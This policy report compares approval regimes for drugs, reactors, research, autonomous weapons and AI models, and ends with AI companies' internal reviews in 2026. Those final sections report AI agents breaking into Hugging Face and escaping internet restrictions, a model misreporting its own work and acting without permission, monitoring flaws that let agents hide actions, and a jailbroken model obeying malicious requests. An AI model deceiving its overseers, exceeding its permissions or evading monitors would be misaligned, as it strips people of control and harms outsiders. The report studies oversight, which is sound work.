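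To check whether most of the missing drugs would have been useless, Peltzman compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand a few years later. If advertising had fooled doctors into prescribing useless drugs, demand should have dropped as they learned better, but it hardly did. He concluded that the law cost patients $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs they never got, and another $50 million because established drugs faced less competition. The savings on ineffective drugs were much smaller. The net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on the $5 billion Americans spent on medicines each year.

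Peltzman thought that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect as the law. In terms of the two-judge example, he was claiming that the law kept out effective and ineffective drugs at about the same rate. His own data leave some doubt about this. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 (20 per cent) as possibly ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, but only nine of 94 from 1964 to 1970 (about 10 per cent). With so few drugs, the fall might have been due to chance.

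*The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) sets out two main criticisms. First, the slowdown began before the law took effect and also happened abroad, so the law may not have caused all of it. Drug companies may have become more careful on their own after thalidomide. Second, sales are a poor measure of health, since worthless patent medicines once sold extremely well.

Peltzman's figures weaken the first criticism. In 1960–61 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, but in 1966–71 only 0.52 times as many. The law is the most likely reason American companies slowed more than British ones. The second criticism is harder to answer, and it makes his dollar figures doubtful, though not the finding that fewer drugs appeared.

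FDA officials replied that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman answered that their criteria were highly subjective and that an unpublished version of their list did show a change. At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged him to name one significant drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman had mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. One of his examples ended up supporting the case for delay, because British doctors later found that practolol could seriously damage the eyes and abdomen, and its maker withdrew it.

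That does not show that the delays were justified in general. Between 1968 and 1972 the FDA approved no new drugs for the heart and circulation. FDA staff told Seidman that one official, who thought there were already enough drugs on the market, had been able to block them. The agency had denied that Americans were missing useful drugs, but the head of its drug bureau retracted those denials in 1974.

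Gieringer measured the harm of delay in lives instead of dollars. He estimated that between 1960 and 1977, drugs cut annual deaths from a group of diseases, including high blood pressure and stroke, by 33 to 68 per 100,000 people. With about 220 million Americans, delaying all that progress by one year would have caused roughly 70,000 to 150,000 deaths. These are best guesses based on death rates and conversations with doctors, and they are for a general delay, not for the delay the FDA actually caused. He does cite federal auditors, who found that four of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster.

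Faster review has also harmed patients. Oraflex, an arthritis drug that the FDA approved on a fast track, poisoned 61 British and 11 American patients before it left the market in 1982. Some patients said nothing else had helped them as much.

The FDA had more reason to fear approving a drug like Oraflex than refusing a safe one. Seidman quotes an FDA commissioner from the 1970s who could not find one case of Congress holding a hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug, but said that hearings into its approvals were too frequent to count.

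Peltzman's article leaves out the law's effects on drug safety. The Cato Institute (2024) says it knows of no published study showing that drugs are safer now than in the thalidomide era. This is limited evidence against approval, because it bears only on what Congress added in 1962. The FDA could already demand proof of safety before then, and Kelsey used that power.

### A different threshold for each disease

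One way to reduce the harm done by caution is to make the standard of proof depend on how much harm a refusal would do. In a conventional trial, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that this threshold came from manufacturing and is the same for every disease. They instead looked for the threshold that would do patients the least total harm for each disease. They took into account the side effects of useless drugs, the loss of useful ones, the number of people with the disease, and the harm to patients who get an ineffective treatment during the trial.

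The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) put the best threshold at 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but at only 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. The FDA's usual standard was therefore far too cautious for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer. The earlier paper put the best threshold at 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 per cent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

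Judges of AI could also relax their standards when a refusal would do more harm, but they would have to consider who bears the risk. A patient with pancreatic cancer who takes a doubtful drug mostly risks her own health for her own possible cure. Gieringer would allow every drug to be sold with a clear label and let such patients decide for themselves. But a warning label on an AI model does little to protect someone whose hospital loses power because a stranger used the model to attack the grid.

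### Nuclear licences

NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016. It had spent about $500 million on the design and application. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety work in 1975, finished its technical review in 2020 and made the approval final in January 2023. That November, NuScale and its first customers cancelled their planned plant because it had become too expensive.

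At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, too, construction caused more delay than approval. The owners applied in March 2008 to build two large reactors and got their licences in February 2012. The reactors began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the expected cost. The review took four years and construction took more than eleven. Safety rules can also slow construction, so regulation may account for some of those eleven years, but much of the delay came from unfinished designs, faulty parts and the bankruptcy of the main contractor.

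In June 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which cut fees for companies developing advanced reactors and told the NRC not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. The first big test of these changes was TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming, which is designed to be cooled by liquid sodium, as Fermi 1 was. The NRC had planned a technical review of about 27 months but finished in about 18, in December 2025, and approved construction in March 2026.

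A regulator can go much faster when the politicians who oversee it insist. Nobody yet knows whether the faster review led to more mistakes, because the reactor is not running. The president also dismissed one of the commissioners in June 2025, and judges who fear for their jobs find it harder to resist a deadline.

### Research ethics boards

American universities and hospitals must usually get approval from an ethics board before experimenting on people. One of the best-documented delays involved a low-risk study of primary care at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues reported that each clinic's board reviewed the same study separately. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The researchers' staff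 spent about 4,680 hours on the process.

The study was the same everywhere, so differences in risk can hardly explain why the boards' verdicts differed so much. When 43 boards each have a veto, at least one will probably refuse even a safe project. If each board independently approved 98 per cent of safe studies, all 43 would approve a given safe study only about 42 per cent of the time. The federal government has since required most multi-site studies to use a single board.

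The benefits of ethics boards are harder to measure than the costs, because a board that prevents an injury leaves no injury to count. The boards were set up after abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. In 2023 GAO recommended that federal officials work out how to measure whether the boards protect people. In 2009 its investigators had made up a surgical gel and sent a dangerous plan for testing it to three boards. Two rejected it and one approved it. Three boards are far too few to estimate an error rate, but a larger test of this kind could show how much the delays protect people.

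### If a rival doesn't wait

Castro expects foreign developers to keep building models whatever American law requires, so a country that makes its developers wait may be overtaken by one that does not. This argument is strongest when the winner gets most of the benefit, as with a military advantage, and when the review lasts longer than the country's lead over its rivals.

Estimates of the American lead over China in AI depend on what is measured. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 compared the best models from each country on a website where users vote for the better of two answers. The American lead fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. But users can like two models almost equally even when one is much better at a difficult task, such as finding flaws in software. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, combined many tests and estimated that Chinese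 models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch's estimate is the more useful one here because it can be compared directly with a delay. A 30-day review, the length of the voluntary American window, would use up about a seventh of a seven-month lead. A review as long as TerraPower's would outlast the lead by nearly a year. However, the estimate covers only models that outsiders can test, and companies in both countries may have better unreleased ones.

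The effect of a delay also depends heavily on whether the company can keep working during the review. If it can start training its next model, a month's wait puts each release back by a month but does not slow development, so the lead shrinks by one month in total. If it cannot start until the judges approve the last model, the delays add up. A company that needs four months to develop each model would take five, and would fall behind by about 2.4 months a year. A seven-month lead would then last about three years. This is a reason to avoid long reviews before training, although only a review before training can address the danger of training itself.

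A delay in America might also slow China. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using Claude's answers on a large scale to train their own models. If Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models, holding those models back would delay the copies.

Competition from rivals doesn't justify skipping a review when the harm would reach everyone. Suppose an American model would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe without a review and a 2 per cent chance with one, while a less careful Chinese rival's model would have a 10 per cent chance. Either catastrophe would kill Americans. If the rival will build its model anyway, its 10 per cent risk exists whether or not the Americans wait, so skipping the review only adds to the danger.

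Winning could still help if the first country to succeed could stop the other from building, or make the other's model safe. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that only the first model would ever be built. If the review gave the rival a chance *x* of getting there first, the total risk with a review would be 2 + 8*x* per cent, which is below 5 per cent as long as *x* is less than 37.5 per cent. People who want to skip the review therefore have to show that the rival would probably overtake, that it would be much more careless, and that the winner could prevent a second attempt. The seven-month gap is evidence only about the first, and it suggests that the rival is unlikely to overtake during a short review.

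### Measuring the delay from AI review

None of these records shows how long an AI review would take. Drug trials take years partly because patients need time to get better or worse, whereas testers can put many questions to an AI model at once. The length of an AI review would depend more on how quickly a regulator could hire competent staff and how often it asked for new tests.

A regulator could measure how long reviews delay projects by publishing the date of every application, question, answer and verdict. These dates would show how much of the wait was due to the judges and how much to the developer. The regulator should also record when the developer would have released the model without the law. If a review took six weeks but the developer's own testing would have taken five of those weeks anyway, the law would have delayed the release by only one week.

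Developers may abandon some models because they expect a long review, and these would never appear in the log. Peltzman faced the same difficulty with drugs that nobody developed. Economists could look for the missing models by comparing how often companies released new ones before and after the law. They could use a country without such a law as a control, as Peltzman used Britain. The comparison between countries would work badly if companies built the same models for every market.

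For models that pose little danger, the regulator could choose at random which ones got a full review and which got a quick one. Comparing their release dates would show how much delay the full review caused. The regulator could also send some safety cases to several panels without telling them. If the verdicts differed widely, some of the delay would be adding no protection. With only a few companies at the frontier, it might take a couple of years to collect enough cases. If the full review added a few weeks and development continued meanwhile, opponents would need an argument other than lost time. Supporters would have to justify a delay of several months for every generation of models by showing that the review prevented harm many times larger than the benefits people were waiting for.

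## Review of AI projects by universities, armed forces and states

Stanford University, the US Defense Department, the Chinese government and the European Union already require some people who work on AI to get approval before they proceed. Each has had to decide when to review a project, who should judge it and whether the verdict is binding, though none set out to rule on whether a company may train a frontier model. All except the EU have been reviewing projects for several years.

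### Research grants at Stanford

Ethics boards at American universities can refuse a study, but *Q&A* from Stanford's School of Humanities and Sciences points out that they are allowed to consider only the effects on participants. A computer scientist could therefore build software for sentencing criminals without any board asking whether the sentences would be fair.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence has used an Ethics and Society Review for research it funds since 2020. The institute describes the review as a check on possible harm to society before proposals are "green-lighted for funding".

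Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal. It sets out the most serious risks to society, to groups within it and to other countries, and explains how the research design reduces them. According to CASBS, a Stanford centre for the behavioural sciences, the funder first judges proposals on merit and passes on only those it wants to support, so the ethics panel doesn't spend time on projects that would not have gone ahead. The panel consists of faculty from several fields. If they are not satisfied, they work with the researchers on the risks and remedies, and the researchers get no money until the process is complete.

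The review covered 41 proposals in its first year, according to *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), and the panel sent 16 of them back for more work. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, surveyed and interviewed the researchers afterwards. The Stanford Daily reports that everyone whose proposal was sent back would voluntarily go through the review again, and that 67 per cent of them said it had influenced the design of their project. Since 67 per cent of 16 is not a whole number, some of this group presumably did not answer that question.

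These answers are encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers' funding had depended on the process they were describing, and some might have improved their plans without it. Nobody has measured whether a project did less harm because of the review. AI conferences also check papers for ethical problems, but *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) observes that earlier studies of those checks did not ask whether they shape research. HAI could learn more by showing outsiders the first and final versions of each plan, without telling them which was which, and by revisiting the projects a few years later.

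Nobody has reported a proposal that the Stanford panel finally refused. The panel influences projects by delaying funding while researchers can still change their plans. A researcher who disagreed could look for a funder that did not use the review. Conferences have refused work, but only after the researchers had done it. NeurIPS, one of the largest, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others with conditions.

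In 2024 Stanford HAI told the National Science Foundation that it had changed the review since 2020, and described the administrative difficulties of setting up such a process.

### Autonomous weapons at the Pentagon

The American military's rule for autonomous weapons is much closer to a green-light review. It dates from 2012, and the version set out in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) took effect in January 2023. It applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon's head of research. Before troops use it, the first two must approve it again, along with the Pentagon's head of acquisition.

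Each approval has seven criteria. Before development, the officials must verify that commanders will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. Its design must account for the risk to anyone who is not a target, and make failures unlikely and limited. The developers need plans for realistic testing and for following the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

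Before the weapon is fielded, the officials require evidence that testers have tried it under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Operators must have adequate training and be able to understand the weapon and switch it off. The officials also require a system for detecting changes that could make the weapon fail, a final legal review, and continued compliance with the AI principles. This process resembles the two approvals in *Certified Safe*.

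Under the directive, the officials are to reduce the danger that the weapon will attack the wrong target "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". They do not have to be sure that this will never happen, and they could not satisfy the directive with a weapon that never fires, because it would not meet the mission objectives.

All the judges and their advisers work for the department that wants the weapon. The judges are senior to the project team, but nobody represents the civilians or allied soldiers whom the weapon might kill by mistake. In a case of "urgent military need", any reviewing official can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts this waiver among the directive's significant loopholes.

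Much military AI never reaches these judges. The Department of Defense exempts software for attacking computer networks, weapons that strike only targets a person has selected, and several kinds of supervised defensive weapon. In 2023 it also exempted weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles by firing at equipment. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" could cover a great deal. For example, a robot dog carrying supplies might have a cannon and fire it at nearby tanks, though tanks usually have people inside. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then responsible for the policy, said the review also does not cover early research and experiments.

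CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon in its own right. This would close a large gap in the review, which can now leave out software that recommends targets as long as a person makes the final selection.

For most of the directive's history, no weapon is known to have gone through the review. A spokesperson said in 2019 that none had been required to. Horowitz confirmed at a 2022 symposium that no part of the department had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. In August 2023 an official told a reporter that the process had started. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) adds that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons or confirm an approval.

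The early count of zero could mean that no project was autonomous enough to need review, that officials had waived the review, or that the review was discouraging people from proposing projects. Lawfare reports that some leaders in the department had treated it as a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous systems. If their staff stopped proposing such weapons, the review prevented projects without anyone recording a refusal, much as the 1962 drug law may have kept some drugs from being developed. The 2023 revision explained the procedure more clearly, and one arms control expert thought it was meant "to give a green light to commanders".

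Congress may know more than the public does about the Pentagon's autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists laws that require the Pentagon to report to the defence committees every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and to notify Congress of every waiver.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Five days after the order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the existing review into law. The bill would also create a record of failures and near misses, according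 to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Without such a record, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether the review has prevented any mistaken attacks. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Senate text may not survive.

The bill would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds. Non-binding guidelines depend even more on enough staff. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about guidelines from 2021. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, but the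 division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, publicly rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Liang reports that the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in response.

### Chatbots in China

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots. Companies do not need approval to train a model, use it internally or offer it only abroad.

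The company tests its own service or hires an assessor, then submits the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can question the chatbot themselves before the national office decides. A technical standard published in February 2024, TC260-003, sets the pass marks, and a largely similar national standard took effect in November 2025.

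| What the 2024 standard checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data, read by people** | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| **Training data, scanned by software** | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| **Answers to test questions** | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| **Questions the model should refuse** | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
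| **Questions the model should answer** | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Without the last row, a chatbot could pass the refusal test by refusing everything. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a company cannot block every sensitive subject.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", and several of these are openly political, such as undermining state power, damaging the country's image and promoting separatism. Others, such as promoting terrorism, would worry most governments. Nine risks concern discrimination, five concern commercial misconduct and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The remaining two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in fields like medicine. Companies must prepare at least 50 test questions for each political or discrimination risk and at least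 20 for each of the others.

None of the 31 risks is about whether a model can break into computers or help somebody make a biological weapon. The 2024 text tells companies to pay attention to those dangers, and to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of them. The existing pass marks would suit these dangers badly, because a service can pass even if one in ten of its test answers is unacceptable. That rate may be tolerable for insults, but not for working instructions for a weapon.

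An American test suggests that registration may reveal little about such dangers. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that, when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The center belongs to a rival government, and it tested a downloaded copy of the model without any filters DeepSeek might add to its own chatbot, though anyone else can download the model too.

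China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by late 2025. It publishes the names of services that pass but not the number that fail. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou who said its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The model passed on the second attempt, after a months-long process. China has shown that a state can review hundreds of AI services, though many are specialised products for one industry. Nobody has published a measurement of how much harm the reviews have prevented, and such a measurement would be of little use outside China if it counted every blocked political answer as a benefit.

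### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mainly regulates what people use AI for. It classes some uses as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants, marking exams, deciding who gets welfare benefits and controlling power grids. Developers of these systems must manage the risks, keep records and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. In most cases, including software that sorts job applicants, developers can assess their own systems.

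An outside assessment is compulsory mainly for AI in products that already need one under other European laws, such as many medical devices. It is also compulsory for systems that identify or classify people by their faces or other physical features, unless the developer has fully applied recognised European standards. The assessor, called a notified body, is usually a private firm approved by a national authority. The developer chooses and pays the firm, as Boeing chose and paid the engineers who checked its aircraft. But the Act makes it harder to shop around by requiring developers to declare that they have not applied to another notified body, and requiring the bodies to tell each other whom they have refused.

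Under the EU AI Act, national authorities can let a system onto the market before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security. This exception is narrower than the Pentagon's waiver. The Act does not cover AI built only for military use, including autonomous weapons.

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems have not started, so there is no record yet of how strict the outside assessors are. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties to December 2027 for systems on its list of high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

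The EU's AI Act does not require approval for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. European product law certifies a product for its intended purpose, and these models do not have one. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation, and the compromise imposed duties but did not require a licence.

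A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training. It must then test the model, reduce any serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. For new models these duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

Since that date the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the sale of a model, have the model withdrawn or recalled, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it has no right to hold up a model's release, even if it learns about the model during training. Companies that signed a voluntary code of practice also give the Commission a safety report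 at around the time of release, but they do not have to wait for a reply.

### What the four regimes can stop

| | Stanford | Directive 3000.09 | China | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage** | Before the research | Before formal development and before fielding | Before public release | Before sale, for high-risk systems only |
| **Judge** | Faculty panel | Senior Pentagon officials | Internet regulator | Usually the developer, sometimes a notified body |
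| **Binding force** | No grant until the review is complete | Binding inside the Pentagon unless waived | Legal condition for release | Legal condition for sale, once the duties start |
| **Recorded refusals** | None reported; 16 of 41 sent back | None made public | No official count | None yet, since the duties have not started |

None of these regimes requires a company to get approval for a training run. The Pentagon comes closest because its officials review weapons before formal development, but a commercial model is not a weapon, so its developer would not have to apply. China and the EU can legally bind large AI companies, but they use this power at or after release, by which time a model may already have escaped from a test or been stolen.

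Of these reviewers, China's regulator is the most independent from the companies it judges, but it is far from neutral about what their chatbots say about the government. The Stanford panel is better placed to consider harm to strangers, but it can influence only people who want its partners' money. Independence from the builder is therefore an incomplete test of a judge, because a regulator with no stake in a company's profits can still judge by the wrong criteria.

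A review can change or stop projects without recording a refusal. Stanford's panel sends projects back until they improve, Chinese companies apply again, and Pentagon staff may never submit a weapon they expect the officials to reject. But outsiders cannot tell whether the judges simply approve everything unless they know how many projects changed and how. Stanford has published figures for its first year. The Pentagon could publish the number of weapons it approved, refused, sent back or excused from review without naming any of them, and China's regulator could do the same for chatbots that failed.

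## Who approves frontier models inside AI companies

No American or European law requires approval for a training run, so the people who can refuse one mostly work for the company building the model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld models and paused training. Both promised to let outsiders watch the work more closely, but gave none of them the power to stop it.

### Committees at OpenAI and Google

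*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies from 2025, describes two kinds of internal judge. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates each model and reports to the company's leaders and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. At Google DeepMind, several internal councils may have to approve a plan when a model's test results cross an alert threshold.

OpenAI's board committee is the better known of these bodies. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, says its four members can halt the release of a system they find unsafe. Their chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, described a weaker power, saying they could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The difference would matter if the company's managers refused a request. Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release,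 because its proceedings are confidential.

The committee is partly independent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left it in 2024. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI, but he can only observe meetings of the for-profit company's board. The other three members also sit on OpenAI's board. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure to raise money. OpenAI also promised them that safety decisions would come before financial ones. The agreements therefore make this committee harder to abolish than an ordinary one, but they do not require OpenAI to publish the committee's verdicts. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the commitments could be "a really big deal" or just words on paper.

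### The board that Microsoft bypassed

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful models before either company released them. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without asking the board first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version of the model and that the board had approved them only afterwards.

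Nobody is known to have been hurt. The board failed because the people running the project decided whether the judges saw it. The American review of pathogen research may have failed for the same reason. Microsoft already had the model and the customers, so it could start without the board's help. A review is harder to bypass if the judges control something the builder needs, such as the grant money at Stanford.

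### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed dangerous abilities and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause training if a model gained one of these abilities before its safeguards were ready. In later versions, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model could go ahead. High-risk cases also went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of its directors.

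These policies also determine how often companies test a model as it grows. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares the intervals by effective compute, the computation used in training adjusted for improvements in method. OpenAI promised new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold. If a dangerous ability appeared soon after one of Google DeepMind's tests, effective compute could grow almost sixfold before the next test was due.

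Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause, so Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It committed instead to publishing safety goals and reports on the risks of its models. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the promise is now weakest when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to take risks. Like any company that writes its own policy, Anthropic could also make the change without anyone else's agreement.

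### What the companies held back in 2026

Six weeks later, in April, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. In Anthropic's tests, the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software. The company gave it to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. Anthropic wrote in its report on the model that the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this decision. The company therefore made its best-known refusal outside its own approval process, and its rules would also have allowed a general release.

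OpenAI employees were already using a model built for very long tasks when it began to fail in ways that the tests before its internal release had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring before giving some employees access again.

The August pause happened because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and early evidence suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then decided job by job what could resume. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for customers.

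OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new monitoring system that can trigger a pause at any hour. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it covers.

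In September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused training on its most capable models. Days later it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explaining the decision to the Wall Street Journal. She said the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and use it in later versions.

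| Decision | Who decided | Main evidence | What it held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos Preview, April** | Anthropic | Skill at exploiting software flaws | General release |
| **Long-task model, by July** | OpenAI | New kinds of failure in internal use | Internal use |
| **Two-week pause, August** | OpenAI | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability | Training |
| **Second pause, September** | OpenAI | An agent evaded internet restrictions | Training and evaluation |
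| **GPT-6.1 Astra, September** | OpenAI | More deception, and acting without permission | Public release |

Nobody outside the two companies could have forced any of these decisions by withholding approval. Governments had less targeted powers. The White House showed in June that it could restrict Anthropic's models through export controls, and since August the European Commission has been able to restrict the sale of a model in Europe. Neither power was designed to stop a training run in California. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court might eventually order changes, but the suit came four months after the breach.

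These decisions count against the claim that a company racing its rivals will never stop itself. OpenAI says the work behind the August pause brought great cost and delay to its research. But Altman said shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A company has an ordinary commercial reason to hold back an assistant that misreports its own work. Holding back a model that customers liked and that endangered only strangers would be harder. Mythos Preview comes closest to that case, because Anthropic gave up sales of its most capable model, though it gained a reputation for caution and kept some important customers. The pauses in August and September came after OpenAI's agents had already escaped.

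### What outside evaluators see

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly in their finished form, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that such tests come too late to prevent harm during internal use, and that a model may recognise them. The tests also reveal little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo says tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because it arose much earlier in development.

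METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit safety group, tried a closer inspection of OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers on its premises and lent them computers that stayed in the building. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and use all of their user's permissions.

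OpenAI learned much more from the pilot review than the public did. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

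Two METR researchers and one from Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face breach, spending six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers wrote that the agents' reports often left out key details or were wrong. Judges with too little time may end up relying on the same kind of system they are judging.

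METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers and publishes some of its findings. Because of its public funding, the institute doesn't have to fear losing a client, but it can still lose its early access if a company stops cooperating. Neither METR nor the institute can forbid a release.

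### The promise to embed evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This would address much of Apollo's complaint, because the evaluators could watch a model develop and question the people building it.

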